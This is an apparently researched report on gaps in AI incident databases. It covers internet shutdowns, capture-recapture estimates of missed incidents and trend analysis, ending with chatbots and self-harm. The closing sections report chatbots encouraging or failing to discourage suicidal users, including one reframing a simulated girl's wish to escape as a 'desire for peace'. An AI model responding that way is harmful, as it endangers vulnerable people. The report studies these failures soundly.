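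The number of open cases had therefore fallen by about 5,400, while confirmed deaths had risen by 876. Some of the other cases may have been duplicates or mistakes, and new ones may have been added. Adding open cases to confirmed deaths would have given a toll of 23,217 in late January and 18,732 in February, which is another reason for a database to keep the two totals separate.

Final figures can differ too. HRANA's *The Crimson Winter*, which covers the first 50 days, reports 7,007 deaths, including 207 members of government forces. Iran's government reported 3,117 in January. Iran Human Rights found that the official list left out at least 27 people named by local governors' offices and 20 named in state media.

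Fear and confiscation continued to destroy or suppress evidence, and restoring internet access does not recover confiscated files. KHRN (2026), a Kurdish human rights group, reports that security bodies threatened people living abroad, and their families in Iran, after they spoke about relatives who had been killed. In IHRNGO's *Widespread Killing of Protesters in Isfahan*, medical sources describe raids on five hospitals and several doctors' homes, in which security forces took more than 500 files on injured protesters.

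Investigators can recover a lot of evidence after a shutdown if witnesses keep their recordings, as happened in Tanzania. During the blackout that began in late October 2025, people filmed the police crackdown on election protests, and activists got some of the footage out in small batches. Once connections returned, the journalist Mike Yambo worked with the Kenyan newspaper *Daily Nation* and the open-source investigation group Bellingcat to reconstruct the killings. According to WITNESS's *Freedom, Truth, and the Power to Speak*, they verified location-tagged videos and images and mapped where the violence had happened.

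### Do shutdowns hide harm?

Research on Syria complicates the claim that shutdowns hide harm. *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) compared daily records of government killings with nationwide internet outages. The government killed significantly more people just before and during outages, especially where its forces were fighting armed opposition groups. Gohdes told EFF, an American digital rights group, that she checked whether this was a coincidence by shifting each outage by up to 30 days in either direction, and the pattern disappeared.

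Gohdes also estimated the number of undocumented killings, and found no systematic increase in under-reporting during outages. In her summary for Good Authority, a political science site, she concludes that the regime wasn't using outages to conceal massacres, "or at least that the strategy is not working". She thinks the regime meant the outages to stop opposition fighters from coordinating.

The number of undocumented deaths can rise even if their share of all deaths stays the same. Suppose 30% of killings always go undocumented, and killings rise from 50 a day to 100 during an outage. Undocumented deaths then double from 15 a day to 30. Gohdes's result also depends on capture-recapture, which can't detect deaths that no group had any chance of recording.

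*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared news reports of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with military records that contained almost all of them. International media were more likely to report an attack if the area had mobile phone coverage. As a result, phone coverage appeared to increase violence in the news data but had no effect in the military data. An AI incident database built from news reports could similarly make well-connected regions look more dangerous because more of their harms become news.

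Weidmann also proposed a test for researchers who have no military records. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without phones. If phones seem to increase small attacks much more than large ones, better reporting is a likely explanation. He found this pattern in Pierskalla and Hollenbach's earlier study of Africa. In their reply, they ranked the attacks by different estimates of the number killed and found no sign of reporting bias. Their objection doesn't affect the Afghan comparison, which checked the news against a separate record of the attacks.

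Both findings can be true because the studies compared different things. Weidmann compared places with and without phone coverage, and a place without coverage may stay that way for years. Gohdes compared periods within one country, where witnesses could report a death once the connection returned. The sources also differed. Gohdes used lists from groups that document deaths, and these groups will add a death weeks after it happened. Weidmann used news data, and an international newspaper is unlikely to report a small attack that is a month old. AIM is more like Weidmann's data, so shutdowns may affect it more than they affected the Syrian lists.

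The type of violence may also affect how much is recorded. *Information Control & State Repression* (Gohdes, 2014) reports that in Syrian provinces with full internet access, about one in four killings targeted particular people, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. The untargeted killings included deaths from bombing and shelling, which are harder to hide than an execution in a cell. If violence is more conspicuous during outages, this could offset some of the loss in reporting.

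Whether a shutdown hides harm therefore depends partly on when people count, as the early and later counts from Iran in 2019 show.

### From state violence to AI harms

All this evidence concerns violence, mostly by states, so applying it to AI harms is an inference. No published study seems to have measured how shutdowns affect AI incident reports. HRANA had to guard against AI-generated content when verifying reports from Iran, but that is a different problem from a shutdown hiding harm done by AI.

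The inference is reasonable because anyone without a connection will struggle to send a report, whatever it is about. The losses could even be greater for AI harms. After a killing, relatives usually know that someone is missing, and Amnesty could use death and burial certificates. A harmful conversation with a chatbot may exist only in the user's account, which the provider can delete. Investigators also seem unlikely to spend thousands of hours on one wrongly stopped welfare payment.

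A shutdown can also prevent AI harm. Most popular chatbots run on distant servers, so they can't give dangerous advice to people who are offline. A fall in reported chatbot incidents during a shutdown may therefore reflect a real fall in harm. But face recognition on a police force's own network might keep working, so wrongful arrests could continue while reports of them stopped. Editors should find out which systems were still running before they interpret a gap in reports.

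Researchers could compare a country's AIM entries before, during and after its shutdowns. But many countries with frequent shutdowns probably have too few entries to give a clear result.

### Keeping a calendar of outages

A database needs a calendar of outages so that editors can tell a period without harm from a period when nobody could report it. Access Now's public dataset is a good starting point. For each outage, the editors should record:

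- when it began and ended, and how certain those times are;
- the area and services it affected;
- which of the database's own sources it cut off, such as a newspaper's website or a partner's phone line;
- the evidence for the outage, and the date an editor last checked it.

Editors also need to know how an outside list counts shutdowns. Access Now counts each exam period in Iraq as a single shutdown, so its figure of six for 2025 covers 36 nationwide interruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region. The calendar should include the dates of all 52 interruptions.

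Editors should mark any period when their main sources were offline as unobserved instead of zero. Suppose a region has 8 entries in January, 9 in February, none during a month-long blackout in March, and 7 in April. If March counts as zero, the average is 6 entries a month. Without March, it is 8. But the editors shouldn't enter 8 for March either, because the events that led to the blackout may have made harm more or less common. If two reports get out during a month-long blackout, the editors should publish "at least 2, partly observed" for that month.

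### Recording offline and moving files safely

People can collect evidence without a connection, but they need to prepare. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, advises them in *File Sharing and Communication During a Shutdown* to download instructions in advance and practise the methods in everyday work. Amnesty's guide recommends encrypting phones, updating apps and backing up files before a shutdown starts. Database operators could also give local partners a paper form, which works when phones have no power.

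Amnesty suggests that people who film an incident pan slowly across the surroundings, including landmarks and street signs if it is safe, and say the time and place aloud. This helps someone else identify the location later. Most AI harms are harder to film than a shooting. If a welfare office stops someone's payments, a partner can photograph the letter and write down when it arrived, what the official said and whether anyone mentioned a computer system. If a chatbot conversation is still visible on a phone, the partner should photograph or save it before the app closes.

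People can then send files between nearby phones over Bluetooth or similar connections, or carry them on an encrypted drive. Apps such as Briar can pass messages from phone to phone without the internet. Amnesty also lists Bridgefy, but security researchers found serious flaws in it in 2020, so partners should look for current advice before relying on any app. Once a file reaches the editors, they can hash it and start a custody log as usual.

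Sending a file immediately is rarely worth risking someone's life. Access Now describes people who climbed to high places or approached military checkpoints to find a signal, and were detained or killed. After the war of June 2025, Iran made unauthorised use of satellite internet a crime punishable by prison or possibly death. Apps that hide files may keep them hidden during a quick look through someone's phone, but not during a thorough forensic search. An editor should therefore never press a partner to send evidence during a shutdown, and should accept a spoken account later if keeping the file would be too dangerous.

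### Late reports

When the connection returns, editors should reopen collection for the period they missed. They can ask partners about those dates, search local news again and contact people who had started a report. They will need to do this more than once, because the lists of Iran's dead took six months or more to compile. A reasonable schedule would be to ask after a week, a month and six months, and to keep accepting reports after that.

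Late reports can create a false surge if the database counts them by the date they arrive. Suppose a country normally has 10 entries a week, and harms continue at the same rate during a two-week blackout. Of the 20 reports expected from those weeks, 12 arrive in week 5 and 8 never arrive.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 (blackout) | Week 4 (blackout) | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
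| **By report date** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 10 |
| **By event date** | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The first row looks like two calm weeks followed by a crisis. The second row removes the false crisis but still shows a dip because of the 8 lost reports. This is another reason to record the event date separately from the report date. The editors should still mark weeks 3 and 4 as partly observed. If nobody knows the exact date of an event, the editors can enter the earliest and latest possible dates.

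Late reports can also split one event into two entries. Suppose a camera at a checkpoint mistakes a man for a wanted suspect on 3 March, and police beat him. The next day a foreign news agency publishes a short report that doesn't name him, and the government shuts down the internet that night. Service returns on 25 March, and the next day a local newspaper publishes the man's name, a video of the arrest and a doctor's report.

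The second article appears 22 days after the first, far outside AIM's four-day window, so AIM would probably create a new entry for it. The database would then show two beatings instead of one, and the better-documented entry might be dated after the shutdown. A longer window would help with this case but miss a report that appears six months later. It would be safer to compare each late report with every entry that has a similar event date and place, however old the entry is, and have a person check the likely matches.

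### Closed interfaces, removed posts and withdrawn services

Editors can lose a source even when the internet is working. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. If a database had relied on it to find deepfakes, a fall in entries that autumn might be due more to the loss of the tool than to a decline in deepfakes. Unlike most shutdowns, a closure like this is usually permanent, so editors can't wait for access to return and then add the incidents they missed. Meta announced the closure five months ahead, which gave editors enough time to use the old and new search methods side by side and measure how many incidents only the old one found.

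Platforms also remove individual posts, and they remove some kinds more often than others. A sexual deepfake breaks most platforms' rules and may disappear quickly, while a screenshot of a chatbot's silly answer can stay up for years. Removal protects the victim, but it can leave an editor with nothing to check. Editors could test a sample of submitted links each month and record, for each kind of harm, what share no longer work. They shouldn't respond to removals by saving everything, because in most countries it is illegal to keep sexual images of children. An editor who finds such an image should report it to the appropriate hotline and record only what that hotline or a lawyer says they may keep.

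When a company withdraws an AI service, people stop using it and testers can no longer examine it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release, and researchers now rely largely on other people's copies of its posts. Reports about a withdrawn service can still arrive years later, when a court case ends or a former user speaks out. The calendar should include the withdrawal date so that nobody mistakes a late report for evidence that the service is still causing harm.

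## Estimating how many incidents were missed

Even after editors go back and collect reports from the months they missed, some incidents will never reach them. Researchers can sometimes estimate how many by comparing incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt, who estimated London's population in a similar way in 1661.

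### Two lists

Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 incidents are on both. List A therefore contains 60 of B's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B's incidents are typical, A also contains about 30% of all the incidents that happened. So 300 ÷ N = 60 ÷ 200, where N is the total, and rearranging gives:

**N = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ overlap**

The estimate is 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000 incidents. Together the lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, so an estimated 560 are missing from both.

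Chance affects the overlap, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(A × B × (A − overlap) × (B − overlap) ÷ overlap³)**

The margin here is about 190, which gives a range of 810 to 1,190. Short lists give much less precise estimates. For example, lists of 30 and 20 incidents that share 6 give an estimate of 100 with a margin of about 60.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

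- **Closed population:** both lists draw on the same set of incidents, from the same place and period.
- **Correct matching:** the researchers recognise every incident that is on both lists, and never mistake two incidents for one.
- **Independence:** being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
- **Equal chances:** within each list, every incident has the same chance of inclusion.

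A list covering January to June and another covering July to December would have no incidents in common, however complete they were. Matching errors matter because the overlap is the smallest number in the formula. If the researchers miss 20 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500, while false matches lower the estimate.

If the editors of both lists read the same newspapers, the lists might share 120 incidents instead of 60. The estimate would then fall to 300 × 200 ÷ 120 = 500, even though the true total is still 1,000 and each list is as long as before. The formula would put the number of incidents missing from both lists at 120, when it is actually 620. If B's editors instead skip incidents that are already on A, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

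A similar problem arises when some incidents are more likely than others to appear on both lists. Suppose there were 500 car crashes and 500 wrongly refused loans. List A has 250 of the crashes and 50 of the refusals, and list B has 180 and 20. If the lists are independent within each kind of harm, they should share 90 crashes and 2 refusals. The formula then gives 300 × 200 ÷ 92, or about 652, instead of 1,000. Binette and Steorts prove that two-list estimates tend to be too low whenever some cases are more likely than others to appear on each list.

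Stratification estimates each kind of case separately. Here it gives 250 × 180 ÷ 90 = 500 crashes and 50 × 20 ÷ 2 = 500 refusals, which are both correct. But the refusal estimate depends on only two shared refusals. One shared refusal would give 1,000, and three would give about 333.

### Why the AIID and AIM make a poor pair

Anyone trying this on AI incidents would probably start with the AIID and AIM. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably share many sources. A widely covered story is likely to enter both, so they would have more incidents in common than independent lists would, and the estimate would be too low. Adding AIAAIC as a third list would help little, because it also relies on news.

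Errors in the entries could push the estimate up instead. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 AIM entries for 2025 on American chatbot users and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite narratives. Using 77 in the formula instead of 3, with the same overlap, would make the estimate about 26 times as large.

The AIID had six individual cases for that year. With lists of six and three, the formula gives a total of at most 18, when the lists share a single case. The usage-data estimate of 4 million conversations is far higher because nearly all of those conversations had no real chance of reaching either database.

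Capture-recapture estimates leave out harms that no list could record. Suppose a hidden model wrongly refused loans to another 5,000 people, none of whom could have found out. These cases would not appear in list A, list B or the overlap, so the estimate would be the same whether or not they had happened.

No published study seems to have applied capture-recapture to AI incident databases. The method requires knowing how many incidents the databases share, and researchers often lose that information when they merge databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counts each of its 1,331 incidents under only one database, so readers can't calculate the overlap from its totals. Researchers could keep this information by recording every database that held each incident before deleting the duplicates.

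### Three or more lists

A third list can help researchers detect a link between the other two. Take lists A and B again, with their 120 shared incidents, and add list C from a complaint line. The line has no connection to the newspapers and hears about 20% of the 1,000 incidents. The expected counts are:

| Where the incident appears | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A only | 144 |
| B only | 64 |
| C only | 124 |
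| A and B only | 96 |
| A and C only | 36 |
| B and C only | 16 |
| All three | 24 |
| None | Unknown |

Of the 200 incidents on C, 60 (30%) are also on A and 40 (20%) are also on B. If A and B were independent, about 12 of the 200 (30% × 20%) would be on both. The actual number is 24, so A and B are probably not independent.

Researchers usually handle such links with a log-linear model. It treats the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms: one for the overall level, one for each list, one for each pair of lists, and one for all three together. That makes eight terms, but there are only seven known counts, so the researchers have to fix at least one term in advance. They usually set the three-way term to zero. This assumes that the link between A and B is equally strong among the incidents that C recorded and those it missed. The number missing from all three lists is then:

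**missing = (A only × B only × C only × all three) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)**

With the counts in the table, this gives 496 unrecorded incidents. Adding the 504 recorded incidents brings the total back to 1,000. When two lists are linked and the third is independent, a simpler method is to pool the linked lists and use the two-list formula. Together, A and B contain 380 incidents and share 76 with C, which contains 200, so the formula gives 380 × 200 ÷ 76 = 1,000.

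Both calculations work because C is independent of the newspapers. If its callers mostly rang after reading about similar cases, the estimate could be wrong again, and we wouldn't necessarily be able to tell from the seven counts. As Binette and Steorts explain, estimating the number of cases on none of the lists always requires an assumption about how they relate to the listed cases, and we can't test that assumption with the data.

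Adding more lists doesn't remove this problem. In one of Binette and Steorts' calculations, three quarters of cases were on no list and some were moderately easier to catch than others. Adding a third list to the first two reduced the error considerably, but adding three more made almost no difference, and the estimates were still only about half the true total.

Dividing cases among more lists and strata also leaves fewer shared cases in each group. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) reports that in human trafficking data, some pairs of lists normally share no cases. Standard software handles these pairs badly. For two Dutch lists with no shared cases, it estimated the link at −20.8 with a standard error of 5,778, which looks like no evidence of a link. A corrected method gave a p-value of 0.0009, strong evidence that people on one list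 were unlikely to be on the other.

### Estimates of the dead

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians and other scientists, used lists from four Syrian organisations to estimate how many people died in government detention between March 2011 and December 2015. Price, Gohdes and Ball (2016), in *Technical Memo for Amnesty International Report on Deaths in Detention*, found 12,270 documented victims and estimated a total of 17,723. According to HRDAG's *Syria* page, 25% of the killings were unreported.

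The 12,270 includes only victims whose records clearly placed the death in government detention, which is why subtracting it from 17,723 leaves 5,453 deaths, or 31% of the total, rather than 25%. Other records didn't give the circumstances of the death or didn't identify who was responsible. Price and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how many of the people in those records had also died in detention, which raised the documented number to an average of 13,340. That leaves 4,383 deaths, or 25% of 17,723, that none of the four organisations had documented.

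The 25% estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the total runs from 13,409 to 18,713, and its lower end is only 69 deaths above the documented number, so the undocumented share could be anywhere from under 1% to 29%. Price and colleagues think their estimate is more likely too low than too high, because they used a strict definition of a death in detention and no organisation could have recorded a victim whose family never learned of the arrest.

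HRDAG continued this work in *Deaths in custody during the armed conflict in Syria, 2011–2023* (Gargiulo, Shah and Price, 2024), which drew on eight sources instead of four.

The Syrian lists came from separate organisations, but a single database can also supply several lists. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the International Organization for Migration. It names the sources for each fatal incident at sea, and Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media.

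| 2014–2025 | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal incidents | 1,562 | 2,170–2,952 | 53–72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 31,922–41,413 | 62–81% |

The database records a larger share of the deaths than of the incidents because it misses small incidents more often. An incident with few deaths had slightly more than a 60% chance of being recorded, compared with about 75% for larger ones. To allow for this, the model sorts incidents into groups with similar death tolls and similar chances of appearing in each kind of source. The mix of groups can differ between years and between summer and winter.

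One team chose which sources to record for every incident, so the four lists aren't fully separate. If the team stopped after finding one source, the lists would appear to share fewer incidents than they actually did, which would make the two-list formula's estimate too high. Zens and Sigman expect the missing overlap to make their estimate too low, but they acknowledge that for deaths it could be too high or too low.

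A researcher could create lists from the AIID in the same way, by sorting each incident's reports into news articles, court documents and so on. The same problem would arise, because AIID submitters don't always keep looking for more reports either.

### Tests against a known total

Nobody knows the true number of deaths in Syrian detention, so nobody can check the estimate directly. The same is true of modern slavery, where capture-recapture has influenced policy. The British government's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013 was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The version of the data that Binette and Steorts analysed has 2,744 people, of whom only 221 were on more than one list.

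In 2019, critics disputed the assumptions behind such estimates, their stability and their accuracy, and researchers who had produced some of them replied. Binette and Steorts found that the results depended heavily on how much evidence researchers required before their model included a link between two lists. The British interval was 10,000 to 15,000 with one published threshold and 10,000 to 30,000 with a very slightly stricter one. Binette and Steorts recommend publishing the results for a range of thresholds unless there is a good reason to prefer one.

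Binette and Steorts also tested the method on totals they already knew. British local authorities had listed 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. Binette and Steorts left out the remaining 54 and estimated the total of 94 from the overlaps among the 40. They repeated this with other lists and countries. Depending on the method, the typical estimate was 14% to 39% too low, and 60% to 90% of the 95% intervals contained the true total. They call the results "highly encouraging", but this test was easier than the real task because everyone in it had already come to some organisation's attention.

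In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) could compare estimates with the true number because a program counted every action the AI agents took. In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the two relays that delivered the logs, for 15 to 45 seconds at a time. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every record.

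Theodoro pooled two logs of the agents' activity and compared them with a record of what had changed in the system by the end, as the shortcut above pools A and B and compares them with C. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults; counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two logs, which failed at the same time, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

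In other experiments, Theodoro simulated different kinds of lost records. Some kinds made the estimates badly wrong, though nothing in the results showed the error. Theodoro therefore lists six conditions to check before relying on an estimate. The last column of the table adapts them to AI incidents.

| Condition for agent logs | How often the 95% interval was right without it | Equivalent for AI incidents |
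|---|---|---|
| No trusted counter of all actions is available | Not applicable: with a counter, nobody needs an estimate | No complete register of the harm exists |
| Records of the same action match exactly | 89% in one setting, 40% in another | Case numbers or other reliable details identify each victim |
| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch at once | 76% without itemised records; 34–61% when logs lost whole batches | Every type of case can reach at least two lists, and no list loses a large group of cases together |
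| One record is of a different kind | 4% | At least one list doesn't depend on news |
| Actions missing from both logs are as visible in the final state as other actions | 19% | Cases that news and complaint lines miss are as likely as others to reach a court |
| The interval allows for records lost in blocks | 56% | The interval allows for cases that appear or disappear in clusters |

The fifth condition will probably be the hardest to meet for AI incidents, because a person too poor or frightened to call a complaint line is probably also less likely to go to court.

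### A design for one narrow harm

A useful capture-recapture study would need lists of individual cases, because totals such as the FBI's annual figures don't show which victims are also on another list. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combines five sources on deepfake harm, including the AIID and complaints to the FBI, but doesn't claim that together they give an unbiased total.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people in one region wrongly lost welfare payments during 2027 after software flagged them. They could use separate lists of people who won appeals in court, contacted a complaint line or were named in the news. They should count people rather than news stories or lawsuits, and choose cases by the date the payment stopped. Courts are slow, so they should keep collecting records until at least the end of 2028. Appeal records may not mention software, so the researchers would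 also need the welfare agency's records to confirm that software flagged each person.

The court and the complaint line could match cases without sharing names if each converted claim numbers into codes using the same secret key. News articles rarely include claim numbers, so someone would have to match them by comparing names, towns and dates. The researchers should calculate the total both with and without the doubtful matches.

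The lists won't be completely independent, because reporters read court judgments and complaint-line staff should tell callers about their right to appeal. It would be wrong to withhold that advice to improve the estimate, but staff can record each time they give it so that the researchers can see how much it affects the result.

In an invented example, 320 people are on the complaint-line or news lists, 200 are on the court list, and 40 are in both groups. The estimated total is 320 × 200 ÷ 40 = 1,600. Eight of the 40 appealed after the complaint line advised them to. If none of the eight would have appealed without that advice, the court list would have had 192 people and the overlap would have been 32, which gives 320 × 192 ÷ 32 = 1,920. The researchers should publish both estimates with their margins of error, which would each be several hundred people. They should do the same for cases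 that reporters found through the courts.

Separate estimates for speakers of different languages would be worthwhile only if each group had enough shared cases, preferably a few dozen. The researchers should also investigate a random sample of stopped payments from the agency's files, which would include people who never complained, appealed or spoke to a journalist. If the sample suggested 5,000 victims instead of 1,600 to 1,920, the lists would probably be missing a large group of victims, and the sample would be the better basis for an estimate.

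It would be sensible to test the design first on a harm that a regulator already tracks. California requires companies to report crashes involving autonomous vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those reports with the AIID and found that the two sources agreed little better than chance about when risk had changed phase (kappa 0.062). Researchers could list the same crashes from news, court cases and public complaints, estimate the total without looking at the regulator's data, and then compare the estimate with the regulator's count. If the estimate were far off even for crashes, researchers would have little reason to trust the method for welfare payments.

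## Reading counts and trends from an incomplete record

Estimating how many incidents a database missed requires several separate lists. But most people who cite a count want to know whether a harm is becoming more common, and an incomplete record can sometimes show that even if nobody knows how much it leaves out.

### Stable and changing bias

The expected count is the number of harms multiplied by the inclusion probability. Dividing one year's count by the previous year's therefore gives, on average:

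**ratio of counts = ratio of harms × ratio of inclusion probabilities**

If a database records 5% of cases in both years, its count rises or falls in proportion to the number of cases. A constant 50% would give the same trend. But if press attention doubles in the second year and the recorded share rises to 10%, 1,000 wrongly stopped payments in each year would produce 50 entries and then 100.

A total can mislead even if the inclusion probability for each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose the database always records half of car crashes and 1% of wrongly refused loans. In the first year, 100 crashes and 10,000 wrongful refusals produce 150 entries. In the second year, 200 crashes and 5,000 wrongful refusals also produce 150. The total stayed the same although crashes doubled and refusals halved, so trends should be read separately for each kind of harm.

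An analyst can calculate how much a bias would have to change to explain a trend, even though nobody can prove that the bias was stable. If a count triples, and the probability that an incident is included changed by no more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the harm grew by a factor of between 2 and 4.5. If the count rises by only 40%, the same uncertainty means the change in harm could be anything from a 7% fall to a 110% rise.

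Chance matters too. For two independent counts, the usual 95% range is:

**range = ratio of counts, divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ first count + 1 ÷ second count))**

For a rise from 20 entries to 40, the range is 1.2 to 3.4 before anyone allows for a change in bias.

Editors can remove some of the change by comparing only incidents found through outlets, partners and search terms they used in both periods. Self-driving incidents in the AIID had an average reporting delay of 170 days, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, so counts for the latest months tend to be too low. Editors should therefore allow the same time for reports to arrive for each year, for example by comparing the 2026 incidents known by March 2027 with the 2027 incidents known by March 2028.

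The same paper's comparison with California's compulsory collision reports shows how poorly a sparse count can track the real trend. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month and had none in more than half the months. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation.

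These results don't prove that the bias kept changing. The AIID averaged less than one self-driving incident a month, and with numbers that small, chance would hide most trends even if the inclusion probability were constant.

Researchers sometimes try to correct for press attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention and removed its effect from the deepfake incident counts. But if people search for the word because more of them have been victims, this correction removes real harm from the counts along with the effect of publicity.

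### Asking a question the data might answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging trends with data this poor. It starts with a monitoring question in four parts, abbreviated to SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period each count covers.

For example, an analyst might ask how many welfare claimants (subject) whose payments are reviewed by software (opportunity) wrongly lose a payment (risk event) per year (timeframe). Writing the question down first stops the analyst from widening the definition without saying so when an alarming story turns up.

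The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

1. Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Incident databases usually enter at the second tier, as a lower bound on harm. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories:

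| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect those still at risk |

The labels describe direction, not size. A harm can be labeled "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, if use is growing faster than safety is improving.

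The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. Software draws thousands of random values from these ranges and records which trajectory each draw produces, treating changes smaller than about 5% as flat. The more the draws differ in direction, the more weight the software moves to "unclassifiable".

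Good data on how much a system is used can change how a trend in incident counts should be read. Reports of driverless-vehicle crashes to the American road safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. "Mitigating" received a weight of 91%.

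They drew no conclusion about wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches. The AIID's matching entries described six cases in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. No one has a full inventory of searches by state and local police, who run most of them, and the documented arrests are too few to estimate a total from.

### Chatbots and self-harm in the United States

The paper's main case is about the number of conversations per calendar year in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

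Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed 18% were American, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the number up to cover other chatbots. That gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent to all of these users. From OpenAI's published tests, they also estimated that the chatbot's replies were undesirable 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

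| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, which would be a rise, but its conclusion uses the correct division, which shows harm per exposure falling to about 0.56 of its earlier level. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. With the same inputs, about 82% of the random draws come out as mitigating, 14% as escalating and only 4% as flat. The rest of the unclassifiable weight comes from the penalty for disagreement, so the 31.6% is not the chance that nothing changed.

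The fall in the harmful share from 60% to 33% depends on less evidence than it seems to. The calculation estimates harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share again. The two percentages are therefore OpenAI's test results, averaged over each year's conversations. They would be the same even if the estimate of American users were double the true number.

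Comparing annual totals also misses the decline in the second half of 2025. On these assumptions, the total rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025. The number of harmful conversations per week rose from about 31,000 in January 2024 to perhaps 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December 2025.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns against using its tests to estimate ordinary error rates. The company chose test conversations likely to elicit bad replies, so the 4 million figure is probably too high, although other simplifications, such as counting one conversation per user per week, lower it.

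The trend is more certain than the level, but its size is doubtful. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. If the clinicians' figure is closer to the truth, the share at the end of 2025 was about 29%, and harm per exposure for the whole year fell only to 0.7 or 0.8 of its 2024 level, depending on whether the improvement began in August or October.

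The incident databases give very different trends for the same question:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Harm attributed to those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

The rise in the second row comes from composite narratives. One of them uses the same OpenAI statement as the estimate of 4 million, so the database offers little independent support for that estimate. The individual cases tripled, but only from two to six, which is compatible with anything from a modest fall to a fifteenfold increase. The paper's own software is supposed to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches, and the AIID had two for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the database figures as consistent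 with the direction of their estimate, which is true but adds almost no evidence for it.

### Do OpenAI's figures hold for other chatbots?

The calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots, which had about 40% of the estimated traffic by the end of 2025, behaved like ChatGPT. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 replied appropriately in 56% of scenarios, compared with 78% and 86% for two later models. OpenAI's results also improved with later models, but the two companies' tests differ too much to compare the scores. On single messages with a clear risk, even Opus 4.1 scored 97%.

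Other comparisons show large differences between products. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, did worse than general ones on all five measures in simulated teenage crises. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked a simulated suicidal girl directly about her intentions in their first replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions.

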